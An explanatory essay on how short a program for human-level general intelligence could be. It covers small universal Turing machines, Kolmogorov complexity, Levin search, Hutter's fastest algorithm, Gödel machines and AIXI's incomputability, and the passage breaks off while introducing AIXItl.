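# How Short Could a Program for Human-Level General Intelligence Be?

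## The claim that general intelligence needs only a short program

Human-level general intelligence is the ability to match people across most cognitive tasks, including tasks not prepared for in advance. A computer program with that ability could be written as a string of bits, and its length is the number of bits in the string. Writers on computation and artificial intelligence have argued since at least 1950 about how short such a program could be. Length matters partly because it gives a rough idea of how hard a program is to find by blind search. There are about a thousand strings of 10 bits and about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, and each additional bit doubles the number.

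A compact version of the case for a short program turned up in 2016 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In *Open thread, Sep. 26* (2016), one commenter argued that it is quite easy to get a universal Turing machine, which is a single abstract computer that can run any program another computer can run, given that program as input. Filling the machine with a useful program "is another thing entirely", the commenter went on, but that is what evolution and programmers are for. A reply went further. It cited AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, as proof that "a few short lines of code" could hold all the complexity of human-level intelligence, given infinite computing power and some vagueness about how one defines the goal. (A long quarrel followed over whether AIXI is computable at all.)

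These claims are different, though easy to confuse. In the original comment, a modest computer is enough, but the program is still complex. In the reply, the program is simple, but it needs unlimited computing and a goal that somebody else has to write down.

### How small a universal machine can be

A Turing machine consists of a tape divided into cells, a head that is over one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the head reads the symbol in its cell. Based on that symbol and the machine's current state, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. An ordinary Turing machine does one job, such as adding two numbers. A universal Turing machine starts with a coded description of another machine and that machine's input on its tape, then simulates that machine running on that input.

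Claude Shannon asked in 1956 how few states and symbols a universal Turing machine needs, and Neary and Woods (2011) list the results in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*. Marvin Minsky had a machine with 7 states and 4 symbols by 1962, and Rogozhin later found one with 4 states and 6 symbols. In *Four Small Universal Turing Machines*, Neary and Woods (2009) added machines with 5 states and 5 symbols, 6 states and 4 symbols, 9 states and 3 symbols, and 15 states and 2 symbols. The 6-state, 4-symbol machine has 24 entries in its rule table. Each entry either halts the machine or picks one of 6 states, one of 4 symbols and one of 2 directions, which makes 49 possibilities, or about 5.6 bits. The whole table therefore takes roughly 135 bits, or 17 bytes. That figure doesn't count the work of translating a program into the machine's peculiar notation, which the user has to do.

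The record sizes depend heavily on what the designer is allowed to put on the tape beforehand. If the blank parts can be filled with a repeating pattern, 2 states and 4 symbols are enough. The survey by Neary and Woods also describes a machine by Kleine-Büning and Ottmann with 2 states, 3 symbols and a two-dimensional tape on which it never writes. It doesn't need to write because the pattern on the tape repeats the entire program in every block, and the head only follows paths through it. Nearly all the information is in that pattern rather than in the machine, so the usual way of counting size leaves it out.

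Restrictions on a universal machine make it larger. For example, a reversible machine is one whose steps can always be run backwards without ambiguity. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (2026) reports that the smallest known universal reversible machine with 3 states uses 600 symbols. Without the reversibility requirement, a universal machine with 3 states needs only 9 symbols.

States and symbols are awkward units for comparing programs. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a language whose programs are measured in bits, which he invented in 2004 to make the measurement of program length concrete. The language has only three constructs: 00 opens a function, 01 applies one expression to another, and a run of ones closed by a zero stands for a variable. A universal machine written in it takes 232 bits, or 29 bytes. The same machine takes 650 bytes in the programming language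 C, according to the page for Tromp's entry in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. Justine (2022) describes a 383-byte interpreter for the language, small enough to put in front of a compressed file so that the file unpacks itself.

The 2016 comment was right that universality takes very little code, but that doesn't show how long a program for general intelligence must be. The same 29-byte interpreter will run a chess engine, a payroll system or a program that loops forever, and its size gives no information about the size of any of them.

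### A slip about recursion

The commenter also gave a wrong reason for thinking the program could be short, namely that primitive recursion is easy and a universal machine needs nothing more. Primitive recursive functions are those a programmer can build from counting and from loops whose number of rounds is fixed before the loop begins, so they always halt. A universal machine must be able to run programs that never halt, so it can't be primitive recursive. Some functions that always halt aren't primitive recursive either. Another participant in *Open thread, Sep. 26* brought up one example, the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any primitive recursive function.

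The missing piece is unbounded search, a loop that continues until it finds what it is looking for and that may therefore run forever. Stephen Kleene's normal form theorem makes it precise how much of this one needs. For a program e and an input n, the result is

U( the smallest x such that T(e, n, x) holds ).

Here x is a number that encodes every step of a computation. T checks whether x encodes the run of program e on input n, and U reads the answer from the end of that run. T and U are both primitive recursive, but the search for the smallest x is not, and it is the only unbounded loop in the construction. The commenter had thought x encoded only the program and its input, and conceded the point when others explained that it encodes the whole run.

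The correction adds almost no bits to the program, since it only replaces a "for" with a "while". But there is no general method for determining beforehand whether the loop will end, a problem that applies to any scheme for running unknown programs.

### Measuring the length of a program

Program length is the number of bits needed to write a program down for a stated machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that produces x on that machine:

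K_U(x) = the smallest length(p) such that U(p) = x.

The machine U is the reference machine. It can be a Turing machine with a particular rule table, or a programming language.

The Python command `print("0"*10**12)` prints a trillion zeros and is only 17 characters, or 136 bits, long. A file of a trillion coin flips takes up about 125 gigabytes, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the file will print it, because there are too few short programs. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n−20 bits, and each program prints at most one string. Therefore, fewer than one in a million strings can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

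A trillion binary digits of pi look like coin flips, both to the eye and to the usual statistical tests, yet a short program can generate them if it runs long enough. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A program that generates an object proves an upper bound on the object's complexity, but a lower bound requires a proof that no shorter program would work, which is usually much harder to find for a particular object.

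The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given another object y as input, without counting the length of y. Suppose x is the file of coin flips and y is a copy of the same file. In *Binary Lambda Calculus*, the program 0010 copies its input to its output, so four bits are enough on that machine. If y is instead the file of zeros, it doesn't help, and the program needs about a trillion bits. Up to a small overhead, K(x) is at most K(y) + K(x | y), because a program can produce y first and then turn it into x. K(x | y) can therefore be tiny even when K(x) is enormous, so anyone who quotes a conditional complexity should say what y was.

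How much does the choice of reference machine matter? By the invariance theorem, any two universal machines U and V have a constant c such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every object x.

The proof is to put an interpreter for V that runs on U in front of any program for V. The combination runs on U and produces the same object, so c is the length of the interpreter plus a few bits to mark where it ends. By Tromp's figures, a program in binary lambda calculus becomes at most about 650 bytes (5,200 bits) longer in C, since it can be bundled with an interpreter written in C. Translating from C to binary lambda calculus adds more, because an interpreter for C is much longer.

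A difference of 5,200 bits is negligible for a file of a trillion bits, but it is more than 17 times the length of a program that supposedly has 300 bits. The theorem establishes only that c stays the same as x varies, and c can be arbitrarily large for a badly chosen pair of machines (a machine with the wanted program already built in could run it on a one-bit command). Calling a program "a few short lines" therefore tells us nothing about its length unless the language is specified.

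### What "simple" could mean

Many different programs might count as intelligent. Which ones do depends on the specification, which is the test, goal or reward that defines a solution. The length of the shortest program that meets the specification can be written L(S, D, T), where S is the specification, D is the data the program receives free, and T is the number of steps it may take. Allowing more steps can't increase L, because every program that passed before still passes. More free data can increase L by at most the few bits it takes to ignore the surplus.

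The claim that AGI is simple can refer to the length of the program, the time it takes to run, or the amount of information it needs from outside, and people who make the claim rarely say which. A chess program can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A program that plays perfectly needs only the rules and a routine that follows every line of play to its end. It would fit in a page or two of code, but no computer will ever finish running it. A table with the best move for every position would answer at once, but it would be too big to store. Programs that play well in practice fall between these extremes, and much of their strength comes from human knowledge, or from games already played, that went into them beforehand.

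A universal Turing machine can be very small without being exponentially slow. For decades the smallest ones were exponentially slow as far as anybody knew, because Minsky's method of simulation was, and a steep trade-off between size and speed looked quite plausible. Neary and Woods showed that the slowdown came from an inefficient construction. Their own smallest machines need on the order of t^6 steps to simulate t steps of an ordinary Turing machine, compared with t^2 for somewhat larger machines. Leaving constants aside, a thousand steps become 10^18 instead of a million, which is a large slowdown but a polynomial one. This result concerns only interpreters, and the trade-off could be far worse for intelligent programs.

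### Turing's child machine

The idea of writing a small program and letting it learn the rest from the world is much older than the LessWrong thread. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He quoted estimates of the brain's storage between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, leaned towards the low end, and said he would be surprised if the game took more than 10^9, at least against a blind opponent. That is about half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Working every day at that rate, they would produce about 1.1 billion digits.

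Turing thought a quicker method was desirable, and proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it, rather than programming an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. He did not expect the first attempt to be good, so the experimenter would build a child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

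Turing had already described the "evolution and programmers" of 2016 in 1950, and had partly accounted for the information they contribute. An experimenter who picks the best of 1,024 candidate machines contributes at most 10 bits by that choice. One who diagnoses a fault and designs the repair can contribute many more, and they all end up in the child program. Turing also pointed out that if the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. At one per second, day and night, conveying 10^9 bits would take nearly 32 years. He concluded that the machine would need other channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give it orders.

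Turing called it a "hope" that the child machine would need little mechanism, and he never gave a size for its program. He left open whether the machine should be as simple as possible or have a complete system of logical inference built in, and those two programs could differ enormously in length. He had tried one child machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

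### Where evidence could come from

Different evidence bears on different parts of L. With no limit on running time, one can write a short procedure and prove that it solves every problem of a certain kind, or prove that any computable program with certain powers must exceed some length. The human genome is an example of Turing's hereditary material, and one can count its letters, though a newborn also gets a cell, a womb and an upbringing that the letters don't include. The history of life gives some idea of how much search it took to find that genome.

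Experiments are closer to the practical question. Researchers have used computers to search for programs and have trained very small learners, and the results show what short programs can do with limited time and memory. The AI systems that companies have built consist of code and weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), and were produced from training data. The size of each can be measured. Such a system gives an upper bound on L only for the tests it passes and for the data and computing time it had.

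## Proofs that exhaustive search solves any precisely stated problem

Someone who has two algorithms for the same problem and doesn't know which is faster can run both at once and take the first answer. Each algorithm gets half the computing power, so this takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) uses this trick to introduce universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. Universal search runs all possible programs on a fixed schedule until one produces an answer that passes a check.

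Levin search works on inversion problems, where the task is to find some y such that g(y) = x, given a target x and a function g that is quick to compute. In factoring, for example, x is the number to factor, y is a pair of whole numbers, and g multiplies them. Multiplication is quick, so anyone can check a proposed pair of factors, even if it came from a program that nobody understands. The search needs this check because most of the programs it runs print useless output or never halt. If no solution exists, the search runs forever.

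### How Levin search divides the time

There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all get equal shares of the computer's time. Levin search gives a program p of l(p) bits the fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the total time (Hutter, 2002, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*). A 3-bit program gets an eighth of the time, and a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth.

These shares add up to at most 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another. If you toss a coin for each bit until the tosses form a complete program, the chance of getting p is 2^(−l(p)). Two different programs can't both come up, so the chances can't add up to more than 1.

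Suppose that p solves the problem in t steps, including the steps needed to check its answer. When the whole search has taken N steps, p has had 2^(−l(p)) · N of them. It finishes when its share reaches t, which happens at

N = 2^(l(p)) · t.

Some other program may succeed earlier, so this is an upper bound on the cost of the search.

Suppose that running a 100-bit program and checking the solution it produces takes 1,000 steps in total. Since 2^100 is about 1.27 × 10^30, the search may need about 1.3 × 10^33 steps. At 10^18 steps a second, roughly the rate of the largest supercomputers, that would take about 40 million years. Each additional bit doubles the search time, so a thousand such computers working together could find programs only about 10 bits longer in the same time.

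| Length of the program | Steps, at most | Time at 10^18 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1 second |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^27 | 38 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^33 | 40 million years |
| 232 bits | 6.9 × 10^72 | 2 × 10^47 years |

The last row is the length of Tromp's universal machine in binary lambda calculus. A program can therefore be as short as 29 bytes and still be far too long for a blind search to find in practice.

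Search time depends much less on a program's running time than on its length. A program that runs a million times longer takes about a million times longer to find, but so does one that is only 20 bits longer. Levin's measure of complexity therefore adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, l(p) + log₂ t, and the search favours programs for which this sum is small. In the example, the sum is about 110, including 10 from the running time.

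A single processor can't run all programs at once. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that works in rounds. In a round with a budget of B steps, the computer runs each program p of up to log₂ B bits from the start, for B · 2^(−l(p)) steps. If none succeeds, B doubles and the next round begins. All the earlier rounds together take fewer steps than the last one, so the total is below 2^(l(p)+1) · t steps if the successful program exactly uses up its allowance. That limit is twice the number of steps the parallel version takes.

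### What the bound covers

The program p doesn't have to contain the solution, because it can be a method of searching or learning. Hutter uses this to compare Levin search with a cruder schedule, in which program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second step of those left over, and so on (1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, ...). The cruder schedule is slower by at most a constant factor, because Levin search is one of the programs it runs. In the same way, Levin search is at most 2^l times slower than any method that fits in l bits, including methods nobody has invented yet.

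The factor 2^l also stays the same as the problem gets bigger. If a fast factoring program of l bits exists, Levin search will factor numbers of every size in 2^l times the time that program takes. If P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, then Levin search is already a fast way to find those answers wherever they exist. The standard definition of "fast" used here ignores constant factors such as 2^l.

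Prior knowledge can reduce the factor. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, states the method for any probability distribution P over programs, and the search then takes time on the order of t/P(p). Someone with a good idea of what the solution looks like can assign a higher probability to programs of that kind. Chedid recalls that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985 to store the solutions to earlier problems and let new programs call them by short references. If this cuts a solution from 100 bits to 60, the search becomes about a trillion times faster. The other 40 bits are in the stored solutions, and the new program's conditional complexity is low only because it takes those solutions as given.

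### Hutter's fastest and shortest algorithm

Levin search is no use when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices, where he knew of no check that was quicker than the best method of multiplying. His 2002 algorithm replaces the check with a proof. It begins with p\*, a program that computes the right answer but may be slow, or some other exact specification of the function. It then looks for a faster program, together with a proof that the faster program always gives the same answers. Three processes run side by side on an input x:

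- Process A, with 10% of the computer, goes through all the proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof ends by establishing that some program p computes the same function as p\* and never takes longer than a bound t_p, A adds p and t_p to a list.
- Process B, also with 10%, works out the bounds on the list for the particular input x, and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- Process C, with the remaining 80%, runs the best program so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and changes to a better program whenever B has found one. When a run halts, C prints the result.

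For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_t(x) + c_p,

where time_t(x) is the time it takes to compute the bound t_p(x). The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. Because each run is twice as long as the one before, the successful run can be up to twice as long as p needs, and the earlier runs together take about as long again. That makes 4 · t_p(x) steps, which becomes 5 · t_p(x) because C gets only four fifths of the computer's time. The constant d_p is 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)), an exponential factor like Levin's, but it multiplies only the time needed to compute the bound. For matrix multiplication that time is tiny, because the bound is a simple formula in n.

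Most of the cost is in c_p. Process A has no idea where the useful proof is, so it has to go through all the shorter proofs first. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) proofs of up to n bits, checking one takes on the order of n² steps, and A has a tenth of the computer. By the time the proof turns up, C may be in the middle of a long run of some slower program, which can multiply the delay by 4. Hence

c_p = 40 · 2^(n+1) · O(n²),

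where n is the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits this is about 10^309 steps, if the constant hidden in the O is 1. A thousand bits is 125 characters of text, and not many correctness proofs are that short.

Chedid proposes a variant and derives a time bound of O(n²) · t_p(x), with no exponential term, but the derivation has a gap. In a round with budget B, the variant writes out only B · 2^(−n) characters of an n-bit proof, so it can't finish reading the proof until B reaches about n · 2^n. The derivation assumes without proof that the search stops by the time B reaches t_p(x). That can be true only if the input is so large that p itself runs for around 2^n steps. For smaller inputs, the running time still has an exponential term.

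Hutter called his bounds on the constants c_p and d_p "tremendous", and presented the work partly as a warning about O notation, which ignores whether a constant is 1 or 10^42. He ended by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are fast or slow on inputs of practical size. He thought the known examples pointed to slow ones, but allowed that people might just not have found better methods yet.

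Hutter proves that a very short program need not be slower in the long run than a longer one, at least for programs that come with proofs. His algorithm can start from the shortest program that is provably equivalent to p\*. The combination is only a fixed number of bits longer than that program, and it obeys the same kind of time bound. A longer program can save a finite number of steps but can't improve how the running time grows. This fails without the restriction to proofs, because Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and longer ones. Even with the restriction, the finite saving can be 10^309 steps, which is enough to determine whether a program works in practice on any input a person will ever use.

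Hutter's method applies to tasks such as solving satisfiability puzzles or computing the digits of pi, where one can define a correct answer exactly. "For poorly specified problems, Theorem 1 does not help at all," he wrote. Intelligence is one of these problems unless someone first defines it precisely.

### The Gödel machine

Hutter's algorithm never improves its own search for proofs, so it can't reduce the computation that search requires. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, designed a machine that can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an initial program with two components. One acts in the world and can start as any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs about the program as a whole. It works from axioms about the hardware, the initial code, what is known about the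 environment, and a utility function, which assigns a value to the rewards the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

Before the machine rewrites itself, it must prove that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than continuing with the old code. The old code would keep searching, so the comparison includes any better rewrite the machine might have found later. Schmidhuber therefore concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, relative to its axioms and assuming they are consistent.

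In his example of an easy proof, a machine is running a method with an enormous set-up phase. If the environment gives a reward for each lever press, and the axioms include this fact, then a short proof shows that abandoning the set-up to press the lever is better. The machine avoids the huge constant because wasted time lowers its utility, even though O notation leaves that time out.

A Gödel machine relies heavily on its axioms, which count towards the length of its program. It also can't adopt even a very good improvement without a proof that the change is useful, and Schmidhuber concedes that some environments and utility functions make such a proof impossible. The initial proof searcher is a form of Levin search over programs that write proofs, so it needs the usual exponential search time to find the first useful proof, before the machine can improve itself. Schmidhuber estimates that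 the constant slowdowns of Levin's and Hutter's methods are typically far greater than 10^1000. A Gödel machine avoids a delay on that scale only if some short program produces a useful proof early on.

### Enumerating programs and testing them for intelligence

One possible way to find an AGI, based on universal search, is to write a test that scores any program's intelligence, run it on every program of up to n bits for up to s steps each, and keep the program with the highest score. In the LessWrong thread *does kolmogorov complexity imply a bound on self improving*, a commenter argued that the result would be at least as good as the best approximation of AIXI possible with the same computing power, but conceded that the search would need "unimaginably huge computers". Another participant thought the whole discussion seemed like "an empty triviality".

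The result does establish something about program length. If the test takes m bits to write, a searcher containing it takes m + c bits, where c covers the loop, the bookkeeping and the limits n and s (which can be round numbers like 10^9, so they take few bits). The winning program may be a billion bits long, but its Kolmogorov complexity is at most m + c, because "the highest scorer on this test among programs of up to n bits" describes it completely, given a rule for breaking ties. So if any program passes, and search time doesn't matter, the shortest description of a passing program is never much longer than the test.

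That much follows from the mathematics, as does the fact that the search eventually stops. The search takes about 2^(n+1) · s steps. If the limit n is a million bits (125 kilobytes), 2^n is about 10^301,030.

The recipe also works only if some program within the limits passes, and no theorem about search guarantees that one does. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter assumes that such a program exists. He argues that if some Turing machine outperforms human intelligence, then a time-limited version of AIXI will too, up to a very large constant factor in time. People who think the brain is a physical system that a computer could simulate will readily accept the assumption, but it doesn't determine how large n has to be.

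Scoring the programs is harder than listing them. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter compared the listing to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. He called selecting the best output the difficult part, and added that the selection must itself finish in limited time. For factoring, checking a candidate answer takes one multiplication. But Schmidhuber points out in his work on Gödel machines that if an agent is supposed to do well over a lifetime, directly testing one program would use up the entire life, leaving no time to test a second. The search therefore needs a simulated world for these tests, and somebody has to write that world or describe how to generate it.

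Tests of behaviour are also noisy. A good program can have a bad day, and a bad one can be lucky. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, adapts Levin search to this case by repeating the trials until the average score is clear enough. The number of trials needed is about

z²σ² / (margin)²,

where σ is the spread of the scores, the margin is the distance between the program's average and the pass mark, and z depends on the confidence required. With a spread of 0.5, a margin of 0.1 and the usual 95% confidence, that comes to 96 trials. But a search over 2^100 programs gives luck a great many chances. Even if only one bad program in a million passed by accident, about 10^24 bad programs would get through. To expect fewer than one, the searcher needs an error rate below 2^(−100), and by the same formula about 3,300 trials instead of 96. Hernández-Orallo offers the formula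 only as an approximation, since the trials may not be independent, but it suggests that noise adds little to a search that is already exponentially expensive.

More trials don't rule out a program that passes reliably without being intelligent. Hernández-Orallo notes that a lookup table is enough for a task with few instances. The answers to a fixed exam of 200 yes-or-no questions fit in 200 bits, and Levin search would find a program that prints them long before it reached a million-bit program that understood the questions.

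Varying the questions helps, but a search can only select programs by how well they do on the test. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber describes an agent that may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n the left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box 2^n, but the agent isn't given these formulas. The left box is better for the first nine trials, with 900 francs against 512 in the ninth, so a search over those trials will correctly return the rule "open the left box". In the tenth trial the right box is better, with 1,024 francs against 1,000. A program that used both formulas would have switched in time, but it would have scored no higher on the first nine trials, and the search would have reached it later because it is longer.

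## AIXI, a general agent defined in one equation

The search that failed in the two-box example kept only one program. A more cautious method is to keep every program that fits the data so far and combine their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. Ray Solomonoff published this method, called Solomonoff induction, in 1964. Hutter's AIXI adds actions and rewards to it.

### Predicting with every program at once

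A program p gets the weight 2^(−l(p)), the same fraction that Levin search uses to divide the computer's time. Solomonoff's prior for some data x is the total weight of the programs that would have produced it:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Only the bits the machine has read by the time it finishes printing x count towards p. M(x) is also the chance that the reference machine prints something beginning with x when coin tosses supply its input. The predicted chance that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print a 1 next.

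Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the data, and the predictor always chooses the bit with more weight. Whenever it is wrong, the programs that predicted the same bit drop out, and they held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−1000), because the true program never drops out. The total can therefore halve at most 1,000 times, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever.

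*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a similar result for random data. If a computable probability distribution μ generates the bits, the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up to at most about 0.35 · K(μ) on average. This bound covers infinitely many predictions, so the differences must shrink toward zero.

### Reading the equation

A predictor only watches, whereas an agent's actions affect what it sees next. In cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. It lives for m cycles. AIXI's choice in cycle k is

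aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−l(q)),

where the last sum includes every program q that prints the percepts e₁…eₘ when it reads the actions a₁…aₘ. It is easiest to read from right to left:

- Each program q is a possible world. It reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, and it has to print each percept before it reads the next action.
- The weight 2^(−l(q)) is the credence that AIXI gives to that world before it has seen anything.
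- The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life.
- Each Σ over percepts averages over what the agent might see, and each max picks the best action once it has seen it. They alternate because the agent can wait for each percept before it chooses its next action.
- The argmax at the front returns the action with the highest value, where each max returns only the value.

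AIXI needs no separate rule for learning, because the past actions and percepts are fixed and any program that would have printed something different in an earlier cycle is no longer in the sum. The equation also contains nothing about language, vision or other people. Hutter noted that many researchers think intelligence is too complicated for a few formulas. He disagreed "from a theoretical point of view", but thought that practical systems should include special-purpose methods from the start to save computation.

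### Three worlds and two buttons

AIXI sums over infinitely many programs, but three are enough to show how the equation works. Suppose the agent has two buttons, A and B, and only these worlds are possible (real programs for them would be longer):

| World | Length | Weight | Share | Button A pays | Button B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 2 bits | 1/4 | 4/7 | 5 | 0 |
| q₂ | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/7 | 5 | 10 |
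| q₃ | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/7 | 5, but 0 once B has been pressed | 10 the first time, then 0 |

If the agent has one press left, A is worth 5 and B is worth (4·0 + 2·10 + 1·10)/7, or about 4.29, so it presses A.

With two presses left, starting with A gives the agent no information, because A yields 5 in every world. The best expected total from starting with A is 10. Starting with B is a gamble, but it also gives information. If B yields 0, only q₁ remains, and the agent switches to A for a total of 5. If B yields 10, q₂ and q₃ remain at odds of two to one, so pressing B again yields 6.67 on average, for a total of 16.67. These two outcomes have probabilities 4/7 and 3/7, so the expected total from starting with B is also exactly 10, and the two buttons are tied.

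With three presses left, starting with B is worth 15.71 and starting with A is worth 15, so the agent tries B. It explores without being programmed to, because the equation includes the later rewards it can get by using what it learns, and a longer future gives it more time to use it.

If the true world is q₃, exploring loses most of the available reward. An agent with a hundred presses left would start with B, collect 10 and get nothing afterwards, although it could have collected 505 by pressing A until the last turn and then pressing B.

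### In what sense AIXI is the best agent

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights in 2007 to define a measure of intelligence. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ) over all computable worlds μ,

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, on a scale that ends at 1. Apart from technical differences in which worlds count and how one limits the rewards, AIXI gets the highest possible score. This is true by construction, because AIXI is by definition the agent that maximises reward averaged with these weights. Hutter had already ranked agents in a similar way in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He believed that the ranking captured what people mean by intelligence, but acknowledged that he had no proof.

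One reason for doubt is that any single complicated world adds very little to an agent's score. A world whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long contributes at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). Our world might be one of these, and an agent could fail completely in it with almost no effect on its score.

Hutter also showed that no agent can do well in every environment. His heaven-and-hell example has two possible worlds. In one, choosing action 1 first leads to a reward in every later cycle, and choosing action 0 first leads to none. The other world reverses these outcomes, so any agent will get no reward in one of the two.

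In another of Hutter's examples, only one action out of N earns a reward, as with a password. With 20-bit passwords, an unlucky agent makes 1,048,575 wrong tries before it knows the right one. The halving argument doesn't help here, because each failure rules out only one password. The number of mistakes can therefore grow like 2^K, whereas for prediction it was at most K. If an early observation contains the password, the agent hardly has to search. Hutter pointed out that one could also supply special-purpose algorithms in the first percept, though he thought it would be cheating to claim afterwards that none had been built in. The length of AIXI's definition doesn't include information supplied this way.

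Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. This is a weak property, because in the heaven-and-hell example an agent that always takes action 0 has it too. He also expected AIXI to learn every relevant problem in the long run. Twelve years later, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reported that AIXI doesn't explore enough to remove the bias in its prior, so its results need not approach the best possible.

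### Who was right in 2016

AIXI is incomputable even on a computer with infinite speed and memory. "Incomputable" means that no Turing machine can do the calculation, and a Turing machine already has unlimited memory and time. In the 2016 LessWrong thread, one participant held this view, while another thought that only the limits of real computers kept the calculation from finishing.

The first participant argued that long programs can be pruned because their weights tend to zero. Pruning leaves a finite list, but some programs on it will run for a very long time without printing anything, and there is no general way to tell whether they ever will. Even one such program, if it is only 20 bits long, may have more weight than all the pruned programs combined.

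Leike and Hutter give a short proof that Solomonoff's prior, M, is not computable. If it were, a program could use M to print, at every step, a bit to which M assigns a probability of at most one half. After t steps, M would assign the whole sequence a probability of at most 2^(−t). But if a b-bit program prints a sequence, M assigns that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−b), however long it gets. These bounds contradict each other once t is larger than b.

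The proof that AIXI is incomputable is similar. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, suppose that some program computes AIXI's actions. A world can then contain a copy of that program and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does, and 1 in every cycle after the agent first does something else. Because this world is computable, it has some weight w above zero in AIXI's sum over worlds. In this world AIXI gets 0 every cycle and learns to expect 0, until the value of continuing to match the copy falls below w. Doing something else is worth at least w, because the world that would reward it is still in the sum. AIXI must therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction. The proof works for every universal Turing machine.

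Some versions of AIXI can still be approximated in the limit, meaning that a program can print a series of estimates that converges on the right answer. For M, the program runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−l(p)) each time some p finishes printing x. The estimate never decreases, and it converges to M(x). But a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x later, so there is no general way to tell how far the estimate is below M(x). A general rule for when to stop would make M computable, which the proof above rules out.

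AIXI faces two further obstacles. The first is ties, such as the one between the two buttons. If the estimates for two actions keep getting closer, no finite amount of computing can show whether their values are equal or one is slightly higher. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

The second obstacle comes from the original definition for an infinite future, which counts only futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world stops, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues with no further rewards. Under the original definition, AIXI picks the second action. With a corrected definition that counts every reward received, a version of AIXI within ε of the best can be approached in the limit on any universal machine. With the original definition, even that is impossible on some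 universal machines.

If the lifetime m is fixed, there are only finitely many distinct policies, and some program could print one of the best as a finite table. With two possible percepts and 100 cycles, the table has about 2^100 entries. But no single program can find the right table for every lifetime it is given.

Near the end of the thread, the second participant suggested as a compromise that the claim would be true of a machine that could complete an infinite number of steps and then look at the result. Such a machine could also solve the halting problem, which by Leike and Hutter's results is enough to compute AIXI within ε, at least with a finite lifetime or the corrected definition. The "few short lines of code" are plausible too, if they only have to produce the endless series of estimates and not detect when one is good enough to act on. An interpreter takes 29 bytes in binary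 lambda calculus, and the schedule and the sums would probably take a few hundred more.

### AIXItl, the version that halts

Hutter designed AIXItl to be computable. It considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps per cycle. These programs are possible agents rather than possible worlds. In each cycle, every program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

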